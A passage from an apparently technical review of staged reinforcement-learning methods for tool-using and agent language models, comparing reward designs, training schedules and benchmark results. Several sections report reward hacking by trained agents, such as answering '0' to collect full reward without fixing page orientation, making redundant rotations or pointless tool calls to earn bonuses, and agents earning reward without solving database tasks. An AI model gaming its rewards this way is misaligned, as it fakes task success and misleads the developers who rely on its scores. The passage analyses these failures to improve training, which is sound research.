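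This explains the weakness of the answer reward better than the failure of joint training, where the extra reward for a good zoom should have counteracted the pressure to stop zooming. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the joint agent used tools, so it isn't clear how far it fell back on text. They also don't explain how they combined the two kinds of training item. The tool reward depends partly on which image the answer cites, but an ordinary answer doesn't cite an image. The joint run might therefore have failed partly because of how they combined the rewards, and not because simultaneous training is generally a bad idea.

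Two other systems were trained on tool and answer rewards together in a single reinforcement-learning stage, but only after supervised fine-tuning on examples of tool use. Hou and colleagues trained CodeV this way, using a judge model to check whether each tool result contained useful evidence. Guo and colleagues rewarded correct rotations, flips and crops alongside correct answers. Both report good results. An agent may need some skill with its tools before a joint reward works, but it can gain that skill from supervised fine-tuning rather than a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

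### A tool call after the answer

A simpler remedy is to reward the agent for calling tools. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for attempts that reached the right answer and used the zoom tool at least once, because in early runs the model tended not to zoom. Dong and colleagues tested the same kind of bonus in a single stage. It raised the rotated-document score from the answer reward's 62.6 to 71.1, more than half of the way to ToolsRL's 77.3. But it lowered the C score on V-Star by 9.2 points and the S score on HR-Bench by 7.9.

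The bonus doesn't depend on whether the call contributed to the answer. In one attempt shown in the supplement to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the agent had to give the coordinates of a labelled point on a chart. It estimated them as (12.5, 26.0), marked the point to "confirm" them, and then repeated its estimate. The ToolsRL agent drew guide lines before answering and got (13.5, 26.0). The wrong estimate could still have earned the bonus, because close answers on these synthetic charts get partial credit and the bonus required an answer score above 0.5, not an exact answer.

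Other experiments with bonuses had similar problems. Hou and colleagues found that only 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers on V-Star came with a crop containing an object the question asked about. Ma and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer with a tool call. The model then made more calls that corrected mistakes, but also more that spoiled answers it would have got right without the tool.

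In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus for successful tool use only on questions where tools had clearly helped. They identified these questions before reinforcement learning by having their 8-billion-parameter model attempt questions without tools and then with them. The trained model scored 85.9 on V-Star, compared with 77.0 for a version trained with the same bonus on every question, and it also did better on the other eight benchmarks. This is another way to reward useful calls during the final stage, though it still relied on supervised fine-tuning first.

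### The upright-page shortcut

An agent can game the first stage even when each tool call is checked. In one version of Stage 1, Dong and colleagues mixed upright documents with rotated and flipped ones. The agent had to give the number of the upright image, where 0 meant the original. It learned to answer 0 without correcting the orientation.

The reward formula shows why this worked. An upright original scores 1 before the agent does anything. If the agent immediately answers 0, the original is both the best image and the cited one, so the answer earns the full reward. The same answer earns nothing on a rotated page, but an agent that can't yet use a tool reliably may still prefer a guess that often works.

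When Stage 1 contained only rotated and flipped pages, the final score on rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4. The agent also made fewer tool calls, 4.26 per question instead of 6.98, so frequent tool use is a poor measure of skill. The higher call count suggests that the lower-scoring agent had not learned to skip its tools. It may never have learned to recognise the right correction, and so tried one after another when Stage 2 required an answer.

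The score of 79.4 comes from a separate comparison of design choices, and the main comparison gives 77.3 for what seems to be the same method. Scores on VisualProbe and ChartQA-Pro also differ slightly between the two. Dong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancies or report repeated runs. If chance alone can move a score by two points, most of the small differences in the main table mean very little, but the gain on rotated documents is too large to explain that way.

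Agents may be able to game other parts of the reward too. Guo and colleagues added penalties for unnecessary calls after seeing agents rotate images that were already upright, or try every rotation in turn, to collect tool rewards. ToolsRL has no such penalty, so an agent can try all the rotations and flips within its ten turns and still earn full reward if it recognises the upright result. The zoom reward may also be lenient. Dong and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.5, and in their illustration a very loose crop gets the full reward of 1. If the threshold applies to the modified score, a crop containing the whole target could be up to 21 times the target's area and still earn full reward.

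### Did the staged agent simply train for longer?

Each stage of ToolsRL lasted 200 steps. Dong and colleagues don't give the number of steps for the single-stage runs. But when they compare tool use in Stage 2 with tool use in the answer-reward and bonus runs, they say the only difference is whether the agent had Stage 1. This suggests ToolsRL trained for 400 steps in total and those two runs for 200. The joint run may also have had only 200. The main comparison therefore doesn't show that staging is better for a given amount of training.

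Two other staged runs partly test whether longer training explains the gain. One used only the best-call score in Stage 1, and the other used only the cited-call score. Both then went through Stage 2, so they presumably trained for as long as ToolsRL. On rotated documents, they scored 60.3 and 65.4, close to the 62.6 from the answer reward alone, so extra steps don't guarantee a large gain. The best-call agent made many redundant calls during Stage 1, while the cited-call agent made few. Combining the two scores reached 77.3, so what Stage 1 rewards seems to matter more than having a first stage.

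However, those runs spent their first 200 steps on weaker tool rewards, and using those steps on the answer reward instead might have helped more. A fair test would train with the answer reward alone and with the joint reward for 400 steps each. Without that test, ToolsRL provides good evidence that a well-designed tool stage can help, but weaker evidence that it is the best use of the extra training.

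### Tool use without a tool reward

The staged agent kept using its tools after the reward for using them ended. During Stage 2 it made about three to five calls per question, while the agent trained only on answers stayed near one. The bonus raised tool use only modestly, even though it was still in effect. Dong and colleagues conclude that Stage 1 made tool use a lasting habit.

That conclusion seems right about the habit, but call counts don't show whether the agent retained its accuracy. Dong and colleagues don't repeat the Stage 1 tests after Stage 2, so its crops or lines could have become less precise without anyone noticing. Rotations and flips made up about two-thirds of the calls on documents. At 4.26 calls per question, that would be nearly three attempts to correct the orientation, although one call can fix any altered page and 30% of the pages need no correction. The agent evidently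 still relied on some trial and error. Testing it without tools, as Ma and colleagues did, would also show how much of its improvement depends on them.

Models don't always keep using tools they were taught to use. Mao and colleagues first taught their model to use tools by supervised fine-tuning, then tried reinforcement learning without a reward for tool use. Tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. Their tools required the model to write working code, so each call could fail. The supervised stage had also improved the model's counting but made it slightly worse at reading text. Dong and colleagues used simpler tools and kept rotated documents in the Stage 2 training data, where a correct rotation would often lead directly to a better answer. These differences suggest that an outcome reward can preserve tool use if the agent is already skilled enough with the tool for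 it to improve the results. But the two studies also used different base models and kinds of first stage, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

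## Learning valid single actions before whole tasks: Mobile-R1, RODS and scout distillation

ToolsRL's agent had only a few image tools to master, and a program could score how accurately it used each one. Other agents have larger action spaces, and "understanding the action space" can mean at least three skills, which the "heat" command in ALFWorld illustrates. An agent that knows the command's format names the egg and the microwave in the right places, so the command runs. An agent that chooses single actions well uses "heat" when it is at the microwave with a cold egg. An agent that knows how actions change the environment can predict that the egg will then be hot and still in its hand.

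An agent can have one of these skills without the others, and developers have tried teaching each one before whole tasks. RODS starts with format, Mobile-R1 rewards correct single actions after some supervised training, and SCOUT teaches how the environment behaves. Unlike PilotRL, none of them scores how well the agent follows a supplied plan.

### Eight actions on a phone

Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to operate an Android phone. At each turn the agent sees the task, the screen and a record of what it has done. It writes its reasoning, a description of the next action, and a call to one of eight functions:

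| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| click | Taps a point on the screen |
| long_press | Holds a point for a given number of seconds |
| swipe | Drags from one point to another |
| type | Enters text in the active box |
| key | Sends a key event to the phone |
| system_button | Presses Back, Home, Menu or Enter |
| wait | Pauses for a given number of seconds |
| terminate | Ends the task and reports success or failure |

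Stage 1 is supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 trajectories from Chinese apps, with reasoning and actions that human annotators had checked and corrected. Some of these examples show an agent correcting its own mistake. Stage 2 uses GRPO and rewards each action separately:

$$R_{\text{action}} = R_{\text{Act}} + R_{\text{Fmt}}$$

For a click, $R_{\text{Act}}$ is 1 if the point falls inside the box around the correct button and 0 otherwise. Typed text and system buttons must match the annotation exactly. $R_{\text{Fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

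In Stage 3 the agent attempts 100 whole tasks in an Android emulator. It gets four attempts at each task and may take up to 14 actions per attempt. The reward now applies to the whole trajectory:

$$R_{\text{task}} = R_{\text{Fmt}} + R_{\text{Traj}}$$

To compute $R_{\text{Traj}}$, GPT-4o grades the attempt from 0 to 4, and the program divides the grade by 4. An attempt gets 4 for completing the task without redundant steps, 2 for completing part of it, and 0 for achieving nothing useful. GPT-4o is also instructed to consider a higher grade for a valuable attempt at a complex task. Grading attempts this way makes the reward much less sparse than a simple check for success.

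The format reward is now an average over all actions and ranges from −1 to 1. If a malformed action counts as −1, one malformed action in five lowers the reward by 0.4, which is more than a full grade from GPT-4o. Stage 3 therefore still rewards correct formatting quite strongly.

Gu and colleagues checked the judge by having three people grade 30 trajectories. The majority grade matched GPT-4o's on 21 of them and differed by one grade on the other nine. The researchers argue that GRPO mainly needs the right ranking, and the rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92). But they chose trajectories from across the whole range of grades, whereas four attempts at one task by the same model may differ by only one grade, the same size as the judge's errors.

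### Do action rewards trap the agent?

Gu and colleagues argue that action rewards alone leave an agent in a local optimum, where it learns the move that looks best on the current screen but not how to explore or recover from an error. Suppose the task is to open the hotel packages in Fliggy, a travel app, and the agent taps "Hotel" instead of "Hotel Package", as the untrained model did. In Stage 2 the agent loses the action reward for that tap but doesn't have to deal with the page the tap would have opened. In Stage 3 it lands on the wrong page and has to find its way back to complete the task.

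Mobile-R1's main example is about stopping once a task is complete. The agent had to follow the host of a live broadcast. At the last step, the screen already showed "Followed", but the Stage 2 model tried to tap the host's tab again. The Stage 3 model detected the label and ended the task.

The benchmark has 500 annotated trajectories, averaging fewer than four steps. The strict success measure requires every action to be correct, while a looser one counts any task the agent eventually completed.

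| Model | Correct steps | Every step correct | Eventually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B model | 54.5% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| After Stage 1 | 75.7% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| After Stage 2 | 77.7% | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| After Stage 3 | 78.6% | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 71.7% | 32.6% | not reported |

Stage 3 added six flawless trajectories out of 500. GUI-R1-7B, a larger model that another team trained with action rewards alone, still completed more tasks flawlessly.

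These figures also allow a rough test of the claim about recovery. Subtracting flawless trajectories from completed ones shows that the agent made an error and still succeeded in 33 trajectories after Stage 2 and 34 after Stage 3. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence that the task reward taught the agent to recover, although such short tasks may not give it much opportunity.

The case for Stage 2 is stronger. When Gu and colleagues went directly from Stage 1 to Stage 3, the task reward stayed flat and the agent did no better than with supervised fine-tuning alone. They attribute this to how rarely the agent succeeded, but that explanation seems incomplete. After Stage 1, the agent eventually completed 29.8% of the benchmark tasks. If it had the same chance on every training task, all four attempts would fail in only about 24% of groups. The emulator tasks may have been harder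 than the benchmark, or the agent may have succeeded mostly on a few easy tasks. Gu and colleagues also don't compare the sequence with a run that mixes action rewards and task rewards. Such a run would have to alternate between annotated screens and free exploration, because the action reward needs a known correct answer.

*SWIRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another phone system, keeps rewarding single actions to the end of training. It splits the work between a Navigator, which writes the next instruction, and an Interactor, which carries it out. It first trains the Navigator with supervised fine-tuning and the Interactor with reinforcement learning on single actions, then trains the two in turn for 20 rounds. The correct format adds 0.1 to the reward, the correct type of action 0.18, and the correct details, such as where to tap, 0.72. On GUIOdyssey, a set of tasks that span several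 apps, the pair got 51.7% of steps right, compared with 44.2% when GPT-5 replaced the Navigator. This score is based on single steps, so it can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake.

### Scoring calls that achieve nothing

The first stage of RODS asks much less of the agent. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RODS*, trained models on BFCL, where a user makes a series of requests and the agent answers them by calling tools. In Stage 1, a program looks at each round of the agent's output and records one of three kinds of error. Code −3 means broken tags, −2 means a call that violates the tool's schema (for example, invalid JSON), and −1 means a valid call that failed when the environment ran it. If $N$ is the number of rounds and $n_{-k}$ the number that received code $-k$, the two parts of the reward are

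$$r_{\text{format}} = \frac{N - n_{-3}}{N}, \qquad r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{n_{-1}}{n_{-1} + n_{-2}}.$$

The total is $r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}}$, or 0 if the agent made no tool call. It does not depend on whether the agent did what the user wanted.

The published formula has a strange consequence. If every call works, $n_{-1}$ and $n_{-2}$ are both zero, so the program treats the agent as having made no calls and gives it nothing. An agent with one failed call and no other errors gets the full 2 points. This is probably a misprint, because RODS takes its training protocol from an earlier system with a more sensible formula. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, used the same format term but defined the tool term as

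$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{correct}} + C_{\text{error}}},$$

where $C_{\text{correct}}$ counts calls with a correct tool name and valid arguments, and $C_{\text{error}}$ counts calls with a correct name but invalid arguments.

One of the BFCL tasks concerns a car. The user asks for 166 litres in gallons, then asks the agent to start the engine with the doors closed and the parking brake on, and finally wants the distance from San Francisco to Rivermist. Suppose an agent produces these five rounds:

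| Round | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converts 166 litres to gallons | Works |
| 2 | Tries to start the engine too early | Valid call, fails when run |
| 3 | Tries to lock the doors but leaves out an argument | Violates the schema |
| 4 | Writes a call without its closing tag | Broken format |
| 5 | Asks for the distance between the wrong two cities | Works |

Four of the five rounds have the right format, which earns 0.8. Three of the four readable calls have valid arguments, if we count the one that failed when run, so the earlier formula adds 0.75 for a total of 1.55 out of 2. The formula printed for RODS gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Under both formulas, the agent gets most of the available reward even though it satisfied only one of the three requests.

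Later stages use a progress reward instead. If the user makes $M$ requests, it is

$$R_P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} r_t^{\text{state}} \cdot r_t^{\text{exec}}.$$

For each request, $r_t^{\text{state}}$ measures whether the environment ended up in the right state, and $r_t^{\text{exec}}$ measures whether the calls returned the right results. The two are multiplied, so the agent earns credit for a request only if both are right. The agent in the example gets 1/3.

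As in R1-Searcher's first stage, an agent could earn the full reward with one pointless call. *BIRD-RL* (2026), a system for database work, reports that proxy rewards led to reward hacking, in which agents debugging database queries earned reward without solving the problem. Its last stage therefore rewards only the final solution.

### What the format stage contributed

Fang and colleagues put every method they train through the same format stage (Stage 1), and their ablations change only what comes after it, so they don't test RODS without that stage. The main contribution of RODS is to generate new tasks of suitable difficulty during Stage 3. It picks tasks on which the agent's average progress reward is between 0.20 and 0.85, and writes variants with a similar structure. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the BFCL score from 50.0% to 56.0%. The untrained model scored 22.1%,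 so most of the improvement came from the training that all the methods shared.

The best evidence for the shared training comes from comparing the two papers. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 BFCL tasks in one stage, and training collapsed within 70 steps, after improving the success rate by only 10%. Fang and colleagues trained the same model in three stages on a fixed set of 400 tasks, and its score rose from 7.0% to 36.9%. But the staged version also left harder tasks for later, such as those in which a necessary tool is missing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the format first.

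Lu and colleagues moved to the next stage only when validation accuracy had levelled off and gradient size was stable. After the format stage, they taught the environment's rules by rewriting its error messages. Normally, an agent that tries to book a flight with a wrong airport code sees only "No available route". With the rewritten message, it learns that the code is invalid, which suggests looking up the right one. The file system's delete command does not accept full paths, but an agent that uses one normally gets an error saying that the file doesn't exist. The new message explains the restriction. A final stage restores the original messages so that the agent doesn't depend on the hints.

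In the RODS comparison, however, this method beat the fixed set of tasks by less than one point with all three models tested. *Environments as Scaffold* also proposes richer feedback from the environment, arguing that supervised preparation suffers from scarce data and limits exploration.

### Letting a small network explore first

A language model needs a lot of computation to learn how a game works, because it must generate text with billions of parameters for each move. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead use "scouts", neural networks with roughly 10,000 parameters, to explore the game. In their system, SCOUT, a scout receives the game state as numbers, chooses from a small set of moves, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on a CPU.

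Once a scout plays well, a program translates its games into text, and the language model learns to reproduce the moves through supervised fine-tuning. The space for reasoning is blank in these examples because the scout produces no reasoning. The language model then plays whole games for 200 steps of PPO training, where it must also write out its reasoning.

The researchers used six kinds of game, including 4×4 Sudoku, a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to their destinations. These are some of the scores for a 3-billion-parameter model, where 1 is the maximum:

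| Task | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Scout's games only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban with two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cube scrambled by three rotations | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Copying the scout was almost enough on the cube, but on Sudoku the model scored only 0.29 after copying a scout that solved at least 80% of puzzles. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the valid rules but "lacks strategic foresight".

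An agent can make only legal moves and still fail the task. Suppose the top row of a 4×4 puzzle reads 1, 2, blank, blank, and the lower half of the last column already contains a 4. Writing 3 in the third cell breaks no rule, but the last cell would then need a 4, which its column already contains, so the puzzle can no longer be solved.

The interpretation is plausible, though much of the support for it is indirect. The prompt already states the rules of Sudoku, yet the untrained model scored zero with it. The scout must therefore have given the model some ability to apply the rules or use the move format. Counting illegal moves before and after the scout's lessons would separate these possibilities.

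An experiment with a badly trained scout does support the idea. Wang and colleagues stopped a scout after 10% of its training, when it solved 55% of Sudoku puzzles. The language model scored 0.42 after copying this scout and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. The weak scout did no harm, so the model evidently didn't need the scout's strategy for Sudoku. The quality of the scout's moves did matter on the cube, where the final score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 with a weak scout.

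Results from an earlier method, SPA, suggest something similar. SPA teaches a language model how the environment changes by fine-tuning it on its own play, without an expert scout. In the same comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.70 on Sudoku with SPA, but only 0.07 on two-box Sokoban and 0.11 on the hardest cube. Knowing what each move does seems to help much more in Sudoku than in the other two.

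### Why a low score can be a good start

Comparing models right after the first stage can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. On Sudoku, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.41 after copying the scout, 0.74 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.98 after both stages. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model showed the same pattern when it played Sokoban from images, scoring 0.36 after copying, 0.57 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.95 after both stages.

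The scouts also saved computing time. For the hardest cube, the whole SCOUT process used 9.6 GPU-hours, while direct reinforcement learning used 24 for the same number of PPO steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to shorter outputs, because the model starts from examples without long reasoning.

They also tested whether a model would forget earlier games. After learning from scouts in all five games, the model went through reinforcement learning on one game at a time. Its score on FrozenLake, the second game, was 0.89 both before and after this sequence, and its average across the games reached 0.91. A model trained in the same order without scouts averaged 0.37. Skill at earlier games can therefore survive later training, but every stage rewarded winning, so the test doesn't show whether a skill lasts once it is no longer rewarded.

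### What remains to be learned

The first stages differ in what they teach and in what they require from developers. For Mobile-R1, the table refers to the stage that rewards single actions.

| System | What developers need | What the agent learns | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODS | A program that checks each call | To write calls that run | Which call to make, and with what values |
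| Mobile-R1 | The correct action for each screen | To choose the next action on a recorded path | How to recover after leaving that path |
| SCOUT | A fast simulator with few possible moves | What moves do, and often which are good | Planning several moves ahead |

A format checker takes by far the least work of these, but it also does the least to prepare the agent to choose actions. It works for any tool with a defined schema, whereas people had to annotate 24,521 steps for Mobile-R1's dataset. SCOUT avoids annotation, but a scout would be hard to build for a task like customer support, where the possible actions include any sentence the agent might write.

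### Could worked examples do the same job?

Supervised training seems to be a good substitute when the goal is to teach format, and several systems from 2026 use it that way. *CrossEnv* (2026) first trains on examples from single environments, which show how to select tools, fill in arguments and use the results. It then applies reinforcement learning to four levels of increasingly difficult tasks. *GRADUS* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the call format and when to speak to the user, so that the agent succeeds often enough for GRPO to compare successful attempts with failed ones.

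Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the argument most explicitly in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*. Their model decides what an assistant should store in its long-term memory. They found that direct reinforcement learning wasted attempts on malformed JSON, missing fields and misnamed operations, so they begin with on-policy distillation, in which a larger teacher model scores each token of the student's own output. This teaches the student to write valid memories, but not which valid memories will be most useful later. The student learns that through reinforcement learning, which tests whether another model can answer questions from what the student stored.

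Mobile-R1 gives mixed evidence on whether examples can also teach the agent to choose actions. Supervised fine-tuning produced 21 of the 24 points gained in step accuracy on the benchmark. Stage 2 added two more, but it used at least 2,459 trajectories that Stage 1 had not. Gu and colleagues report no result for supervised fine-tuning on all of that data.

The researchers also tried each version on 50 random tasks on real phones, where the results were different. Success dipped slightly after supervised fine-tuning, but by the end of reinforcement learning it was 24 percentage points higher than at the start. With 50 tasks, the slight dip could easily be chance. Still, the benchmark may exaggerate the value of examples, because it rewards an agent for choosing the same actions as the people who annotated the training data.

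Agents trained on examples can also do poorly with unfamiliar tools. Fang and colleagues compared ToolACE-2, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example tool calls, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by RODS. ToolACE-2 scored higher on the original BFCL tasks, 38.4% to 30.9%. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, ToolACE-2 scored 10.0%, the Llama model before RODS training 19.5%, and the RODS model 25.0%. The two trained models had different training data, so the reversal can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone. Still, it suggests that developers should test agents on unfamiliar tools after the first stage.

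A separate stage may not be necessary if the agent gets some reward for using its tools while it learns the task. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent trained without such a reward quickly stopped writing code, as the models in the early CodeV runs had. Its programs had failed because of missing imports, undefined variables and bad indentation. The remedy was to add a reward for tool calls to the outcome reward from the start and to change its weight during training.

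## Changing the reward at once or gradually: ToolRL and stage-aware weighting

Developers can change a reward in one step or gradually. PilotRL drops its adherence reward between two passes through the data, while other systems adjust a reward's weight over many updates. The effect of either change depends on how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

### When a reward cancels out

If every rollout in a GRPO group earns the same adherence reward, that reward adds the same amount to each score and to the group's mean, and the standard deviation doesn't change. Suppose four attempts at the egg task all follow the plan and two succeed. Their total rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the adherence reward, the totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are the same.

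A fully mastered skill therefore produces no gradient, and removing its reward changes nothing until the agent lapses. But an agent that follows its plan in 98% of attempts will still produce at least one violation in about 28% of groups of 16. If all 16 attempts complete the task but one ignores the plan, that attempt gets an advantage of about −3.9 with the adherence reward and 0 without it, so keeping the reward strongly discourages lapses.

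### A success that ignores the plan

The two rewards can also conflict. Suppose the agent makes these four attempts at a task:

| Attempt | Success | Adherence | Advantage, success only | Advantage, both rewards summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan and succeeds | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Ignores the plan and succeeds | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Follows the plan and fails | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |
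| Follows the plan and fails | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces both successes equally when it uses the success reward alone. Adding the adherence reward makes it discourage the disobedient success exactly as much as the two failures. If a developer then drops the adherence reward all at once, GRPO switches from discouraging the disobedient success to reinforcing it from one update to the next.

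A gradual change spreads such reversals over training. If the adherence reward has weight $w$, the four totals are $1+w$, $1$, $w$ and $w$, and the attempt that succeeds without following the guidance gets a positive advantage once $w$ falls below 2/3. Its advantage is +0.30 at a weight of 0.5 and +0.70 at 0.25. Groups with other mixtures of outcomes reverse at other weights.

But fading the reward has almost no effect in a group where every attempt fails. With the same adherence scores, the totals are then $w$, $0$, $w$ and $w$. As with ALFWorld's small penalty for invalid actions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the attempt that scored 0 for adherence gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only when the weight is also tiny.) On tasks that the agent always fails, the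 adherence reward therefore keeps its full effect until its weight is almost zero, then loses it abruptly, even if the schedule is gradual.

This may help explain a result in *GDPO*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an additional reward for answers under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers ran over the limit, and the number clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that training tends to favour the easier reward, almost regardless of its weight. When all the attempts at a problem are wrong, or all are right, only length distinguishes them, so the length reward's weight hardly matters.

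They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, on a tool-calling task where the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward. The model produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. This fits the idea that the division gives small rewards much of their influence.

Their own algorithm, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. On the tool-calling task, it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs. However, GDPO would not resolve the conflict in the table. The disobedient success is the only violation among four attempts, so its adherence score becomes −1.73, which outweighs the +1 for succeeding. Before GDPO rescales the whole batch, the disobedient success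 totals −0.73, while the obedient failures each total −0.42.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reward can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it can't. Their method starts with a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state of the environment, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

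$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Any policy that is optimal with this added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Apart from rescaling the original reward, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every environment. Any other added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows something more about the environment.

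The reason is easiest to see without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). When an agent moves through a series of states, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the added rewards sum to the last state's potential minus the first's. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every end state. The sum is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does.

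Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a bicycle to illustrate the problem. The agent loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If a developer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent can collect points forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. A potential-based reward also takes away 3 points for each move back, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did originally. In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, a bonus for riding towards the goal produced an agent that rode in circles.

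When GRPO adds up the rewards for a whole attempt, however, an undiscounted potential-based reward has no effect. Every attempt in a group starts from the same state, so each receives the same extra amount, which cancels out like the reward for a mastered skill. Potential-based rewards can still help algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. But in the simple form of GRPO that most of these systems use, an extra reward can change what the agent learns only if it lacks the guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

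With an adherence reward, two attempts can start in the same kitchen and both deliver a hot egg, yet earn different totals because only one followed the plan. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* about bonuses for subgoals such as picking up a key. Giving the bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which attempt scores best. A bonus at every step can also favour longer attempts. If each turn that followed instructions in ALFWorld earned 0.1 and success earned 1, an agent that delivered the egg in ten such turns would get 2 points, while one that followed instructions for all 50 turns without finishing would get 5.

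### Whether to remove the reward

If only finishing the task matters, this is a good reason to remove the adherence reward eventually. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed how this can work in small problems without language models. Their agent learned the value of following advice separately from the value of its actions for the task, and the weight of the advice in its choices fell steadily to zero. In a two-by-two grid, an "expert" rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal, but the agent still learned the best route. The best settings phased out this bad advice over five episodes and good advice over 50.

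The guarantee returns once the weight reaches zero, whether the change is sudden or gradual. A language model may have more trouble recovering than an agent in a tiny grid, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model samples. If early training has made the agent follow its plan in 99.9% of attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one that ignores the plan. The agent may then keep following bad plans long after the reward for following them has been removed.

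A developer who wants obedience for its own sake has the opposite reason to keep rewarding it. Suppose a customer-service agent must follow a company's refund procedure, but the outcome reward only measures whether the customer got the refund. Skipping the procedure may then be the best policy for that reward, so a guarantee that the best policy is preserved doesn't help this developer.

A compromise is to reward adherence only when the agent succeeds, much as Lucy's developers rewarded good searching only after a right answer. In the four-attempt example, the totals become 2, 1, 0 and 0. The successful attempt that followed the guidance gets an advantage of +1.51, the successful one that didn't gets +0.30, and each failure gets −0.90. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of rule in mathematics, rewarding short answers only when they were correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics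 competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. As with Lucy's reward, an agent that rarely succeeds would learn little from this rule, so it would need the ordinary adherence reward first.

### ToolRL's fixed, abrupt and gradual schedules

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compared abrupt and gradual changes directly. They trained small models on 4,000 requests for tool calls, with a correct answer for each. The researchers had split longer conversations into single steps, so the model never had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. Its format reward was 1 if the output had the required parts in the right order. A correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3:

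$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} - 3.$$

If the correct call were to heat an egg in the microwave, an agent could earn one point for the tool's name, one for the names of the two parameters, and one for each parameter's value. An agent that named the fridge instead of the microwave would earn three of the four points, for a reward of 1.5.

Qian and colleagues expected format to be easier to learn, so they tried giving it more weight in the reward at first. One schedule changed the weights abruptly after 30 steps of a run that lasted a little over 100, and another changed them gradually throughout the run.

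| Schedule | Format reward | Correctness reward | Correctness range ÷ format range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 6 |
| Fixed, equal maximums | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Abrupt, first 30 steps | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Abrupt, after step 30 | 0 to 0.5 | −3 to 3 | 12 |
| Gradual, start | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 1 |
| Gradual, end | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 | 3 |

The next table shows overall accuracy on BFCL, the tool-use benchmark that RODS also used.

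| Schedule | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Fixed, equal maximums | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Abrupt | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| Gradual | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% | 48.8% |

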